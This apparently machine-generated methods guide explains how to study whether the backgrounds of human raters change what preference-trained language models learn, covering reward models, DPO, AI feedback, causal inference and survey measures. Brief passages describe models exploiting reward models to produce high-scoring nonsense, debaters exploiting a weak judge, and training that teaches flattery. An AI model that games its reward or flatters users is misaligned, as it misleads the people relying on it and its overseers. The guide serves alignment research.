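# How to study whether the background of human trainers changes what an aligned AI model learns

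## How human feedback trains a model, and who gives it

A large language model starts out as a program that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, a developer trains it further, partly on human judgements. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, and the developer tunes the model towards the preferred kind of answer. The best-known form of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference-based training is a wider term that also covers some newer methods that do not use reinforcement learning. Researchers call the people who compare the answers annotators, raters, labellers or evaluators, and "trainer" covers all of them.

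Trainers differ in country, age, politics and expertise, among other things. It is hard to measure whether, and how much, these differences affect the finished model, because a trainer's judgement passes through several steps before it changes the model.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the training that follows pretraining into imitation of example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Unlike the correctness of a sum, a trainer's judgment of which of two correct answers sounds fairer might well depend on their politics, so the preference stage is the natural place to look for an effect of background.

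### From one judgement to a trained model

Lambert illustrates style with a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One answer briskly tells the user that they'll be fine and should run through the slides, sleep, and stop overthinking. The other begins with sympathy, suggests a single practice run, and tells the user to choose the one or two most important points and then rest. The two answers give nearly the same advice, and a trainer sees them side by side and picks one.

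Trainers usually compare two answers by marking a point on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", while Anthropic's early work used eight points, which rules out ties. Developers then commonly record only which answer the trainer preferred. A trainer who mildly prefers a warm answer to a brisk one therefore produces the same record as a trainer who finds the brisk one insulting.

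The next step turns many such records into numbers. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a score $r$ and ties the probability of preferring answer A to answer B to the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if the warm answer scores one point higher, and 88% if it scores two points higher. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

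Nobody can collect judgements on every answer a model might give, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict them. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score $r(x, y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. For each preference pair, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, training pushes down the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

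The loss is about 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, but about 1.31 when it scores the chosen answer one point below, which leads to a larger correction.

Then comes the optimisation. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The quantity it maximises has two parts:

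$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ in the probabilities they give to answers. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The penalty matters because the reward model is only an approximation, and a language model trained only to maximize the reward model's scores often produces nonsense that scores highly.

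During this stage the reward model scores many answers that no trainer has read. It applies the patterns it found in a limited set of judgements, such as a preference for warmth over briskness, to every answer. The taste of relatively few people could therefore spread through the trained model's behaviour, or could get lost if the reward model picks up the wrong pattern.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the objective above, which has an exact solution: the best model takes each answer's probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, that equation expresses the score of an answer through the model's own probabilities. Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and the rescaling term cancels, because both answers belong to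 the same prompt. What remains is a loss that needs only the language model and the preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_c, y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

- $D$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
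- $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$; $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the frozen starting model gives to the same answer.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function again.

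Each fraction is the factor by which an answer's probability has changed since training began. At the start, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the warm answer and halves that of the brisk one, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order change its parameters most.

DPO is simpler to run than the full procedure, which makes it more practical for an experimenter studying trainers to train several models on different groups' judgements. It still relies on the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry formula, because its loss is derived from that formula.

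### One set of scores for everybody

The formula gives each answer one score, regardless of who is judging. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 70 of 100 trainers choose the warm answer. The best-fitting score difference is then $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. Those 70 votes could come from 100 people who share a mild preference for warmth, or from 50 people who choose the warm answer nine times in ten and 50 who choose it half the time. The fitted score difference is the same in both cases, so the reward model can't distinguish between the two groups.

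*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists this as a limitation that better engineering within RLHF cannot remove. Three of the field's founding papers reported that trainers agreed with each other, and with researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. The usual procedure treats the remaining disagreement as noise, and where preferences really differ, the majority's preference prevails.

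An agreement rate of 70% is weak evidence about background, however, because trainers with the same background also disagree when they are tired or when two answers are nearly equal in quality. To separate this noise from a difference between groups, a researcher needs a dataset that records who made each judgement as well as which answer won. Casper and colleagues cite a proof by Zhao and colleagues (2016) that a mixture of several reward functions cannot be recovered from binary preferences alone, without further context.

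Their appendix describes the process more accurately. In the textbook version, a single human $\mathcal{H}$, an item $x_i$ and random noise $\epsilon_i$ together produce a piece of feedback $y_i$. In the revised version, people are drawn from a distribution and have two roles. One person may help to produce the item, for instance by holding the conversation that the model replies to, and another person (or the same one) judges it. Each acts in their own context, which may change from hour to hour, and the judge sees a rendering of the item that may leave things out. The person who writes the prompt therefore shapes the data even if somebody else does all the rating. Whether the same person should do both is unsettled. Lambert mentions the worry, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman, that people who rate replies to their own prompts teach the model to flatter.

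### Where background can act

Background here means what a trainer brings to the task: demographic group, politics, values, personality, expertise and prior beliefs. It excludes what the employer supplies, such as instructions, pay, time limits and screen layout. The distinction matters because a trainer with firm views on a topic may also have a long guideline document that specifies how to rate it. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional trainers follow such instructions or their own values. If they follow the instructions closely, background could matter a good deal in a survey but very little in a company's actual data.

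There are five stages at which it can make a difference.

1. Who is recruited. OpenAI's published procedure for its early instruction-following models included choosing trainers whose judgements agreed with those of its researchers. Casper and colleagues see a clear selection effect there. Such a test can narrow the range of views in a pool even when the pool looks diverse on paper.
2. What they are shown. In Anthropic's early data collection, trainers could talk to the model about anything they liked. People with different interests then produce different items, and a gap between two groups' ratings may be a gap between their topics.
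3. How they judge. Taste and values act here, and so does competence: in one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, evaluators with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.
4. How the developer combines the judgements. A minority view can be present in the data and absent from the reward model.
5. Who evaluates the result. The usual check on a reward model is to train a language model with it and ask people whether they like the answers. That is the same kind of signal that went in, so errors in training and errors in testing go together. If trainers and evaluators share a taste, a model fitted to that taste will simply look good.

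A finding at one stage of training doesn't necessarily hold at the next. Two groups can rate the same answers differently and still produce nearly identical models, because averaging removes the differences or because they concern only a few items. Optimisation may also amplify a small but consistent bias in the ratings.

### Who the trainers have been

Casper and colleagues report the best-known figures on trainers, which date from 2022. OpenAI said that roughly half of the trainers for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old. Anthropic said that the group who provided data for its helpful and harmless assistant was 68% white, from an initial pool that was 82% white. The group was closer to the general population on sex and some other dimensions.

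These two pools differ so much that no general statement about "the typical trainer" of 2022 would fit both. The figures also don't show that the trainers' backgrounds affected the models. Studies from that period found that ChatGPT models became more politically slanted after RLHF, but Casper and colleagues say the cause remains unclear. Recruitment, instructions and the researchers' own judgements could all have contributed, and nobody had varied one while holding the others constant.

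The figures also describe past practice. According to Lambert's 2026 account, the preference data for the most popular models comes from professional workforces, which developers hire through specialist vendors such as Scale AI. A smaller contract might cost around $500,000 and run for six weeks. Data arrives in weekly batches, and more of the early batches is discarded for poor quality than of the later ones. Labelling in mathematics and programming is in such demand that buyers must book it weeks ahead. Buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions that include priorities and corner cases.

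None of that describes who the workers are. Lambert still lists as open questions who completes the data, whether anyone maintains a diverse population, and how many people it would take to represent one. He calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the pipeline, and notes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public datasets released for models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Outsiders therefore cannot trace a current commercial model back to its trainers, so researchers who want to study the effect of trainers' backgrounds have to recruit trainers and train new models.

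Besides choosing whom to recruit, companies filter feedback through vendors, instructions and the rejection of early batches. If a company discards judgements that depart from its guidelines, it may also discard some of the influence of trainers' backgrounds. A volunteer study without such filters would then overstate that influence in commercial training.

### When the trainer is another model

Much of the feedback now comes from AI models instead of people. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars a prompt, while a judgement from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Most of the popular datasets for DPO now consist of AI judgements.

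The method entered wide use with Anthropic's Constitutional AI in 2022. Its developers write a list of principles, called the constitution. A model first criticises and revises its own answers against those principles, and the revised answers serve as training examples. Then a model receives a prompt, two answers and a principle, and picks the answer that better fits the principle. These picks replace human preference pairs, and the rest of the training proceeds as before. In a later variant, a model writes a checklist, or rubric, for each prompt, and another pass scores the answers against it.

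It is uncertain how far AI feedback has replaced human feedback. Lambert says that academic work finds AI preferences about as good as human ones, while the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside those companies knows how much of each went into training the latest models. Some studies get the best results by sending difficult items to people and the bulk to a model. AI judges have biases, including a preference for long answers and for answers that resemble their own output. In three experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, people disagreed with AI feedback in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases, depending on the task.

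Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. The claim that human data has low bias is somewhat doubtful here, because human judgements have low bias only relative to the people who supplied them. If another pool of people would have judged differently, the claim needs testing.

People's backgrounds can also matter when an AI gives the feedback, because people wrote the principles, designed the judge's prompt, and produced the text and feedback the judge learned from. Anthropic has experimented with training models on principles that outside groups drew up collectively. This changes the background of the people who write the principles, whereas an older experiment would have changed the background of the raters. Fewer people are involved in writing principles than in rating responses, and each of them affects far more judgements.

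### The argument for experiments on people

The idea of using social science methods to study the people who give feedback predates chatbots. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) starts from a plan to teach an AI system human values by asking people a very large number of questions. The only remaining uncertainty would be in the machine learning if people answered every question reliably, but they have biases, lack specialist knowledge and can only think through so much. For some questions, the correct answer also depends on the community. Only experiments can establish how good people's answers are and which ways of asking improve them, because these are facts about human psychology.

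Irving and Askell's main example was debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that honest arguments would win, so that a strong judge could settle questions they could not have answered alone, but debaters would learn to exploit a weak judge's flaws and amplify the judge's biases. Irving and Askell suspected that judges need to be above some threshold of ability for debate to work, and did not know whether people are above it.

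"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) proposed replacing the AI debaters with people, because AI systems at the time could not hold such a debate in ordinary language. Two people argue, one of them instructed to lie, before a human judge who does not know the answer. The experimenters do know it, so they can count how often the judge picks the right side. The paper reports some informal trials. In one version, the debaters argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge at the end. The honest player won most of the time. In another, experts debated theoretical computer science before a layperson, who believed the liar because the layperson had misunderstood the question and the honest debater had not noticed. In a second debate, on a different topic, judges were allowed to ask questions, and all of them picked the honest side.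 Two debates are too few to support conclusions about people in general, and the paper draws none, but they show how a detail of procedure can matter more than the quality of the judge.

Current models argue fluently, so the practical reason for the substitution no longer holds, but the questions about judges still matter. Irving and Askell asked how well people judge with no preparation, whether one can tell good judges from bad, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, and whether training improves it. They also asked which questions people answer well, which rules make a debate easier to judge, and whether teams do better than individuals. They modelled this work on forecasting research. In that field, Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who consistently outpredicted their peers and many professionals, and a short course in probability improved people's forecasts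 for a year or more. Irving and Askell hoped for similarly skilled "superjudges". Later experiments on judges have studied some of these questions.

The argument is of limited use for studying background, for two reasons. It mostly concerns alignment with one person's values, with groups left as a further difficulty. It also treats differences between people mainly as differences in skill, though it allows for some lasting disagreement among people who all answer well. A researcher can measure skill when an answer key exists, for example by having doctors and laypeople rate the same medical answers and checking their ratings against the facts to learn whether expertise helps.

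The case of the panicking presenter has no correct answer to check trainers against. Irving and Askell warned that any filter for good judges needs scrutiny in case it biases the choice of judges. It is hard to see how a filter could avoid this bias on questions of taste or politics, where it can only compare a trainer with other people and so passes those who agree with whoever set the standard. OpenAI took the same risk when it selected trainers for agreement with its own researchers.

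## Choosing the question: what can be randomised when background cannot

Researchers cannot randomly assign a trainer's age, nationality or politics the way they can randomly assign patients to receive a medicine. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated patients alike, on average, in everything except the medicine. To study background, researchers have to compare people who already differ in the trait of interest, and those people will differ in other ways too. Sixty-year-olds in a pool of trainers will probably differ from thirty-year-olds in schooling, free time and familiarity with chatbots, and any of those could cause a gap in their ratings.

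Statisticians and philosophers have argued for decades about whether it means anything to call such a gap "the effect of" a trait like age, mostly in the context of race and sex discrimination. Their argument also helps identify what an experimenter can randomise instead.

### Can a fixed trait be a cause?

The statistician Paul Holland takes the strictest position. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) starts from a unit $u$, such as a school pupil, who could take either a new arithmetic course $t$ or the standard course $c$. The pupil has two potential outcomes, the test score $Y_t(u)$ after the new course and the test score $Y_c(u)$ after the standard one. The effect of the new course on this pupil is $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$. Nobody can observe both scores, because the pupil takes only one course. But if a lottery decides which pupils take which course, the difference between the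 two groups' average scores estimates the average effect.

This definition only works if the same unit could have received either treatment, a rule that Holland and his colleague Donald Rubin summarised as "no causation without manipulation". Holland compares three explanations of a student's good exam result: her teacher coached her, she studied, or she is a woman. Coaching fits the definition, since the teacher might not have coached her. Being a woman is an attribute, and in Holland's view a student with a different value of that attribute would not be the same unit. The second potential outcome is therefore undefined, and the third explanation can only mean that women did better than men on average. Studying is harder to classify because it is voluntary, and an experimenter who imposed it would change what it is.

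The manipulation only has to be possible in principle. Allocating medical school places by lottery would be outrageous but is conceivable, so medical expertise could be a cause under this rule, while year of birth could not. A political past is somewhere in between. Elwert, in *Causation and Manipulation III*, objects that some population scientists have stretched Holland's rule so far that even marriage and divorce no longer count as causes. He thinks it is enough that some outside influence could have changed the decision. By that standard, joining a party at twenty could be a cause of later judgements, though nobody running a rating study can assign it retroactively.

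Other scholars reject the restriction altogether. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Judea Pearl and James Heckman are among those who require only an imagined intervention that sets the variable to another value. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, stays neutral on whether unmanipulable causes exist. He is concerned with whether one can change race while holding everything else about the person fixed, more than with whether someone of another race would still be the same person. He points out that there are too many ways to try. One could change a person's appearance, how others in one setting see them, or whether they live in a society with racial disparities, and each change is a different experiment with a different result. Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism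 About Race*, defends suspending judgement.

This dispute matters less for a study of trainers than one might expect, because a researcher who sides with Pearl still has to say which imagined change to a trainer's background they mean, and cannot carry it out.

### Perceptions, bundles and signals

Researchers on discrimination got round this problem by manipulating how a trait is perceived instead of the trait itself, an approach described in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011). For example, an experimenter can send employers the same job application under a randomly assigned name that suggests either a Black or a white applicant.

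This solution doesn't transfer directly to a study of trainers, because the trait belongs to the person judging rather than, as in a hiring study, the person being judged. Randomising perceptions would show whether trainers rate an answer differently when they think the user is old or young, not whether the trainers' own backgrounds affect what the model learns.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements, some of which an experimenter can change. They propose two designs, one that exposes people to a racial cue and one that compares people within a single group who differ in one manipulable element. In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow's lecture slides for the same project, Wasow and Sen (2025) recommend using elements that are closely associated with race but can be changed. Surnames are an example, since about 90% of people called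 Washington are Black and 98% of people called Yoder are white. The background of trainers can be divided into elements in a similar way. Researchers cannot assign a trainer's profession or party, but they can give half of a group of laypeople the medical facts that a doctor would know. They can also manipulate the salience of party by asking half of the trainers about it before the rating task and the other half afterwards, so that only the first half have it freshly in mind while rating.

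There are two main objections to the bundle. Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won’t Cooperate with Reality*, likes the approach but suspects that it manipulates the conditions under which people encounter race rather than race itself. Weinberger objects that a name on an application is a signal of race, not part of it. The signal works in an experiment only because it tracks race outside the experiment. So the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, who ran the best-known study of this kind, first surveyed people about which names sounded Black, and dropped Maurice and Jerome because respondents did not hear them that way.

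Both objections apply to salience. Asking trainers about their party changes how much they are thinking about politics without changing their politics. If the question has no effect on ratings, politics may be irrelevant to the task, or it may already be on the trainers' minds all the time, so a reminder adds nothing. A null result is therefore weak evidence about how much identity matters. Giving facts to laypeople has a similar limit, since doctors also have years of practice in weighing them.

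### Four questions, four estimands

"Does the background of trainers matter?" covers at least four questions, and researchers need to choose one before they recruit anyone. An estimand is the exact quantity that a study aims to estimate. Let $J_{ij}$ be the judgement of trainer $i$ on item $j$, and let $G_i$ be the trainer's group. For example, $J_{ij}$ could be 1 if the trainer prefers the warm answer to the panicking presenter and 0 if the trainer prefers the brisk one.

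**Do groups rate the same items differently?** The estimand is a difference between two averages over the same items:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_{ij} \mid G_i = a] - \mathbb{E}[J_{ij} \mid G_i = b]$$

Researchers can't randomise a trainer's background, but they can randomly assign the items each trainer sees. This stops groups from choosing different topics, though any gap between them is still descriptive and doesn't show that background caused it. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drew all items for its 1,095 American and German participants from one set of 1,761 prompts with answers.

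**Does changing the pool's composition change the model?** For this question, the outcome is a measurement on a trained model, such as how often it gives warm answers. The estimand needs more notation, so it comes below.

**Does a manipulable part of background change the feedback?** Let $J_{ij}(1)$ be the judgement a trainer would give after a short course, a fact sheet or a reminder of identity, and $J_{ij}(0)$ the judgement the same trainer would give without it. The estimand is

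$$\mathbb{E}[J_{ij}(1) - J_{ij}(0)]$$

and random assignment of trainers identifies it in the ordinary way. Courses bring one complication. If some people skip the course, the experiment measures the effect of being offered it. Holland discusses the same problem with pupils whom a teacher encourages to study. To get from the effect of encouragement to the effect of studying, one has to assume that encouragement does nothing to the test score by any other route.

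**Does background alter the effect of a procedure?** Now let 1 and 0 stand for two ways of collecting ratings, such as with and without a detailed guideline. The estimand is the effect in one group minus the effect in the other:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_{ij}(1) - J_{ij}(0) \mid G_i = a] - \mathbb{E}[J_{ij}(1) - J_{ij}(0) \mid G_i = b]$$

If the researcher randomly assigns the procedure within each group of trainers, the difference it makes in each group is a causal effect. Statisticians call the difference between these two effects an interaction, and its cause is as uncertain as that of any other difference between the groups.

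### Assigning the pool instead of the person

Holland's objection does not apply to the composition question, because the unit is a planned training project rather than a person. Each project has a starting model, a set of instructions and a budget of, say, 5,000 ratings. The ratings could come from a pool that is 20% conservative or from one that is 80% conservative, so both potential outcomes make sense, and a researcher can randomly assign each project to a pool.

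Let $c_1$ and $c_0$ be the two compositions. The estimand is

$$\tau(c_1, c_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[M(T_{c_1}, I, s)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[M(T_{c_0}, I, s)\big]$$

- $M$ is the outcome measured on the finished model.
- $T_{c}$ is a set of trainers drawn at random from the available people so that the groups have the shares in $c$.
- $I$ is the set of items they judge, drawn from the same source for both compositions.
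- $s$ is everything random in the training run, such as the seed and the order of the data.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible draws of trainers, items and runs.

The averaging affects how to divide the budget between trainers and training runs. A researcher can copy the starting model exactly and train one copy on each pool with the same items and seed, which is as close as anyone gets to seeing both potential outcomes. But with twenty runs on the ratings of one set of 100 conservatives, the researcher learns very precisely how those 100 people affect a model, and not whether another 100 would have the same effect. If, for illustration, the outcome has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between draws of trainers and 2 points between runs on the same draw, the average of twenty runs on a single draw has a standard error of about 4.0 points. Four runs on each of five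 fresh draws take the same computing time and reduce the standard error to about 1.8 points.

The quantity $\tau$ measures an effect of recruitment. A developer who recruits more conservatives through a given platform also gets their ages, schooling, working hours and reasons for signing up, and $\tau$ includes the effects of all of these. This makes it useful to a developer deciding whom to hire, or a regulator deciding whether to require a diverse pool, but it does not show that being conservative caused anyone's ratings. If next year's conservatives on the platform are younger, $\tau$ may change even though nothing about conservatism has changed.

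Holland's remark that an effect is always relative to another cause applies here too, because "more conservatives" could mean replacing liberals or adding to them. Adding people also adds data. Ali and colleagues kept the amount of data equal by taking the same number of ratings from each group. They then tuned separate models on feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, and report that the models behaved differently. In the notation above, they compared a pool that was 100% one group with a pool that was 0%. They repeated the comparison on seven starting models, which is a good check on whether the result depends on the model but adds no new trainers.

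The definition also includes the instructions given to trainers, because a composition effect holds only for the guideline they followed. Casper and colleagues call these instructions a second layer of arbitrary choice.

### Two groups that differ in age as well as politics

All numbers in this example are invented. A researcher recruits 100 liberal and 100 conservative trainers and shows them pairs of answers, one warm and one brisk. Seventy of the liberals are under 45, compared with 30 of the conservatives. The table gives the share of judgements in favour of the warm answer.

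| | Under 45 | 45 and over | Raw average | Average at equal ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal trainers | 70% | 50% | 64% | 60% |
| Conservative trainers | 70% | 40% | 49% | 55% |
| Gap | 0 points | 10 points | 15 points | 5 points |

The raw average for liberals is $0.7 \times 70 + 0.3 \times 50 = 64$. To equalise ages, the researcher counts each young liberal as $50/70$ of a person and each older liberal as $50/30$, and swaps the two weights for conservatives, so that both groups are half young and half old. The gap between the groups falls from 15 points to 5. Weighting makes the estimates less precise, because each group of 100 now carries about as much information as 84 unweighted trainers.

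A developer who would hire conservatives through this same channel, with no quota for age, should use the raw 15-point gap, because that channel supplies older trainers. A developer who fixes the age mix in advance should use the 5-point gap. The comparison shows that age explains much of the raw gap, but it doesn't show whether politics makes people dislike warm answers, because the groups may still differ in religion, region or income.

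Even at equal ages, the gap between liberals and conservatives depends on the age mix used to weight it. It is 3 points with the liberals' age mix and 7 with the conservatives', because the groups disagree only among older trainers. Researchers who report an adjusted gap should state which population they adjusted to.

A gap in ratings is also a poor guide to the gap between models. With the unweighted pools and formulas from the previous section, an all-liberal pool favours the warm answer 64% of the time, which gives that answer a Bradley–Terry score 0.58 higher than the brisk one. A half-and-half pool gives 56.5% and a difference of 0.26, and an all-conservative pool gives 49% and −0.04. Assume that the starting model writes each answer half the time, that $\beta$ is 0.1, and that training reaches its exact optimum. The finished model then writes the warm answer 99.7% of the time after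 training on the liberal pool, 93% after the mixed pool and 40% after the conservative pool. Each step between pools lowers the average rating by 7.5 points, but the first lowers the model's rate of warm answers by about 6 points and the second by about 53, because the second changes which answer the pool prefers. Real training is messier, but a comparison of two single-group pools may still badly overstate, or understate, the effect of a change from 30% to 50%.

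### Adjusting for things that group membership shapes

Equalising ages can be informative, but equalising every trait is a problem because some traits may be results of the one under study. Many studies do something close to this by putting every trait they recorded into one regression.

People's politics can change which news they follow. If conservative trainers dislike an answer because of something they have read, comparing trainers with the same news habits removes part of the difference that the researcher wanted to measure. Adjusting for age avoids this problem because politics cannot change a person's age. For ethnicity and sex, nearly every adjustment has the problem. Wasow and Sen's slides describe everything as "post-treatment" with race, meaning that it comes after the supposed cause. In health research, *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health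 Inequalities* adds that whether to adjust for social position can depend on when it is measured. Social position at birth might distort a comparison between races and so need adjustment, whereas the same person's position as an adult may be one of the ways in which race affected their health. For trainers, parents' education would correspond to position at birth, and the trainer's own education to position as an adult.

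Ali and colleagues analyse their ratings with a regression that includes country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity together. The figure for Black participants therefore compares them with White participants of the same politics. If being Black in the United States shapes a person's politics, and politics shapes their ratings, the ethnicity figure leaves out that part of the difference. The figure is a reasonable description of the difference between people who match on the other four traits, but it is not the whole difference between Black and White trainers, so the raw gap should be reported beside it.

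Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that researchers cannot tell whether a factor distorts a comparison or is part of the trait being studied until they have said what the trait consists of. For example, churchgoing could be a separate fact about a conservative trainer or part of what makes the trainer conservative. Researchers who equalise churchgoing have assumed it is separate, usually without noticing. The data can't settle the question, because the answer depends on a theory of what conservatism is.

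To help with part of this, Greiner advises in *Timing Is Everything* fixing the moment when the treatment begins and holding constant only what came before. Choosing that moment is partly a judgement about responsibility. Employers usually aren't held responsible for discrimination that applicants suffered at school, so a study of hiring may compare applicants with equal education. A university that spends less on women's sport because its women students show less interest may not be excused in the same way, since earlier stereotyping probably shaped that interest.

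For pool composition, the treatment begins when the developer chooses whom to recruit. Whatever happens afterwards, such as who drops out, rushes or fails the entry test, is a consequence of that choice and part of its effect. Adjusting for it can seriously bias the estimate. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) discuss the same problem in criminal justice, where many studies include only people the police have already arrested, although race may have influenced the arrest.

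An entry test for trainers can act like the arrest. In the invented example of liberals and conservatives, before any weighting, imagine that each person judges one pair and that a test of agreement with the developer's own staff passes 90% of those who prefer the warm answer and 30% of those who prefer the brisk one. Among those who pass, 84% of liberals and 74% of conservatives prefer the warm answer. The test has shrunk the gap from 15 points to 10 without changing anyone's mind. The 10-point gap is correct for the people who end up rating for this developer, but it underestimates the gap between liberal and conservative applicants. A researcher who records the applicants' judgements before the test can report both gaps.

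The table sets out, for each question, a design that fits it and the most that a good result would justify.

| Question | Design | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Do groups rate the same items differently? | Recruit from each group, assign items by lot from one shared set, and report the gap raw and at a stated age mix | People recruited this way from group *a* rate these items higher than people from group *b*, for reasons unknown |
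| Does changing the pool composition change the model? | Assign compositions by lot to planned training projects, with fresh draws of trainers and equal numbers of ratings | Recruiting this pool instead of that one changes the model by this much, under these instructions |
| Does a manipulable part of background change the feedback? | Assign trainers by lot to a course, a fact sheet or a reminder of identity before they rate | The course, facts or reminder changed these trainers' ratings |
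| Does background alter the effect of a procedure? | Assign the procedure by lot within each group and compare the two effects | The procedure changes ratings more in group *a* than in group *b*, for reasons unknown |

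## Measuring the trainers: survey questions and psychological scales

A study that compares liberal with conservative trainers needs a rule for who counts as liberal. Researchers usually ask the trainers, so the wording of the question affects who ends up in which group. They can also ask about beliefs that can't be reliably inferred from party or age, such as how much harm a trainer thinks hateful language does.

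### Demographic questions and their categories

The number of groups grows quickly as characteristics are added. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) reports 60 groups of respondents in each of two datasets: OpinionQA, which is built from Pew Research Center surveys, and PRISM, which collects people's conversations with chatbots and their feedback on them. OpinionQA uses 12 characteristics, including income, religion and citizenship, and PRISM uses nine, including employment and proficiency in English. If a researcher tests 60 groups at the usual 5% level and background makes no difference, about three groups will look different by chance. It is safer to pick a few characteristics before seeing any ratings.

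Broad categories cause the opposite problem, because they can hide differences between the people they group together. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five rating datasets with 2,614 raters, and the only characteristics recorded in all five were age, gender, race and education. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) coded race as white or other because most of its 100 raters were white. That puts Black and Asian raters in the same category, so if they differed from white raters in opposite directions, the differences would cancel out. Researchers can merge narrow categories later but can't split broad ones, so it is better to ask for year of birth than for an age band.

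Some demographic questions can put respondents at risk. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, recruited in 21 countries and set gender quotas for men and women only, because collecting data on non-binary gender is unsafe in many countries.

Studies usually measure political views with a single question. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked 1,800 Americans to place themselves on a scale from 1 (left) to 7 (right). *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) used a five-point question and recruited at least 100 people at each point, which guards against having very few strong conservatives in the pool.

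However, a single left–right scale leaves out a lot. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that views on some issues, such as labour unions and the death penalty, were almost unrelated to the liberal–conservative axis, and that individuals mixed liberal and conservative answers. An alternative is to ask about specific issues and average the answers, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did with questions on income equality, public ownership and government responsibility. All three questions are about economics, so the index would misplace a trainer whose conservatism is mainly religious.

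### Scales for values, personality and reasoning

Psychologists measure broader traits by averaging a person's answers to a set of questions. The table gives one question, lightly paraphrased, from each of the main instruments.

| Instrument | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2 (36 questions) | Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue. | 1 to 5, by how well it describes the respondent |
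| Short Schwartz value survey (10 questions) | How important is power (authority, wealth) as a guiding principle in your life? | Rating of importance |
| Mini-IPIP, a short Big Five test (20 questions) | I have a vivid imagination. | 1 to 5, by how accurate it is |
| Cognitive Reflection Test (3 questions) | A bat and a ball cost $1.10. The bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | A number: 5 cents, though 10 comes to mind first |
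| AI risk scale (4 questions) | Unchecked AI development could threaten humanity's existence. | 1 to 7, by agreement |

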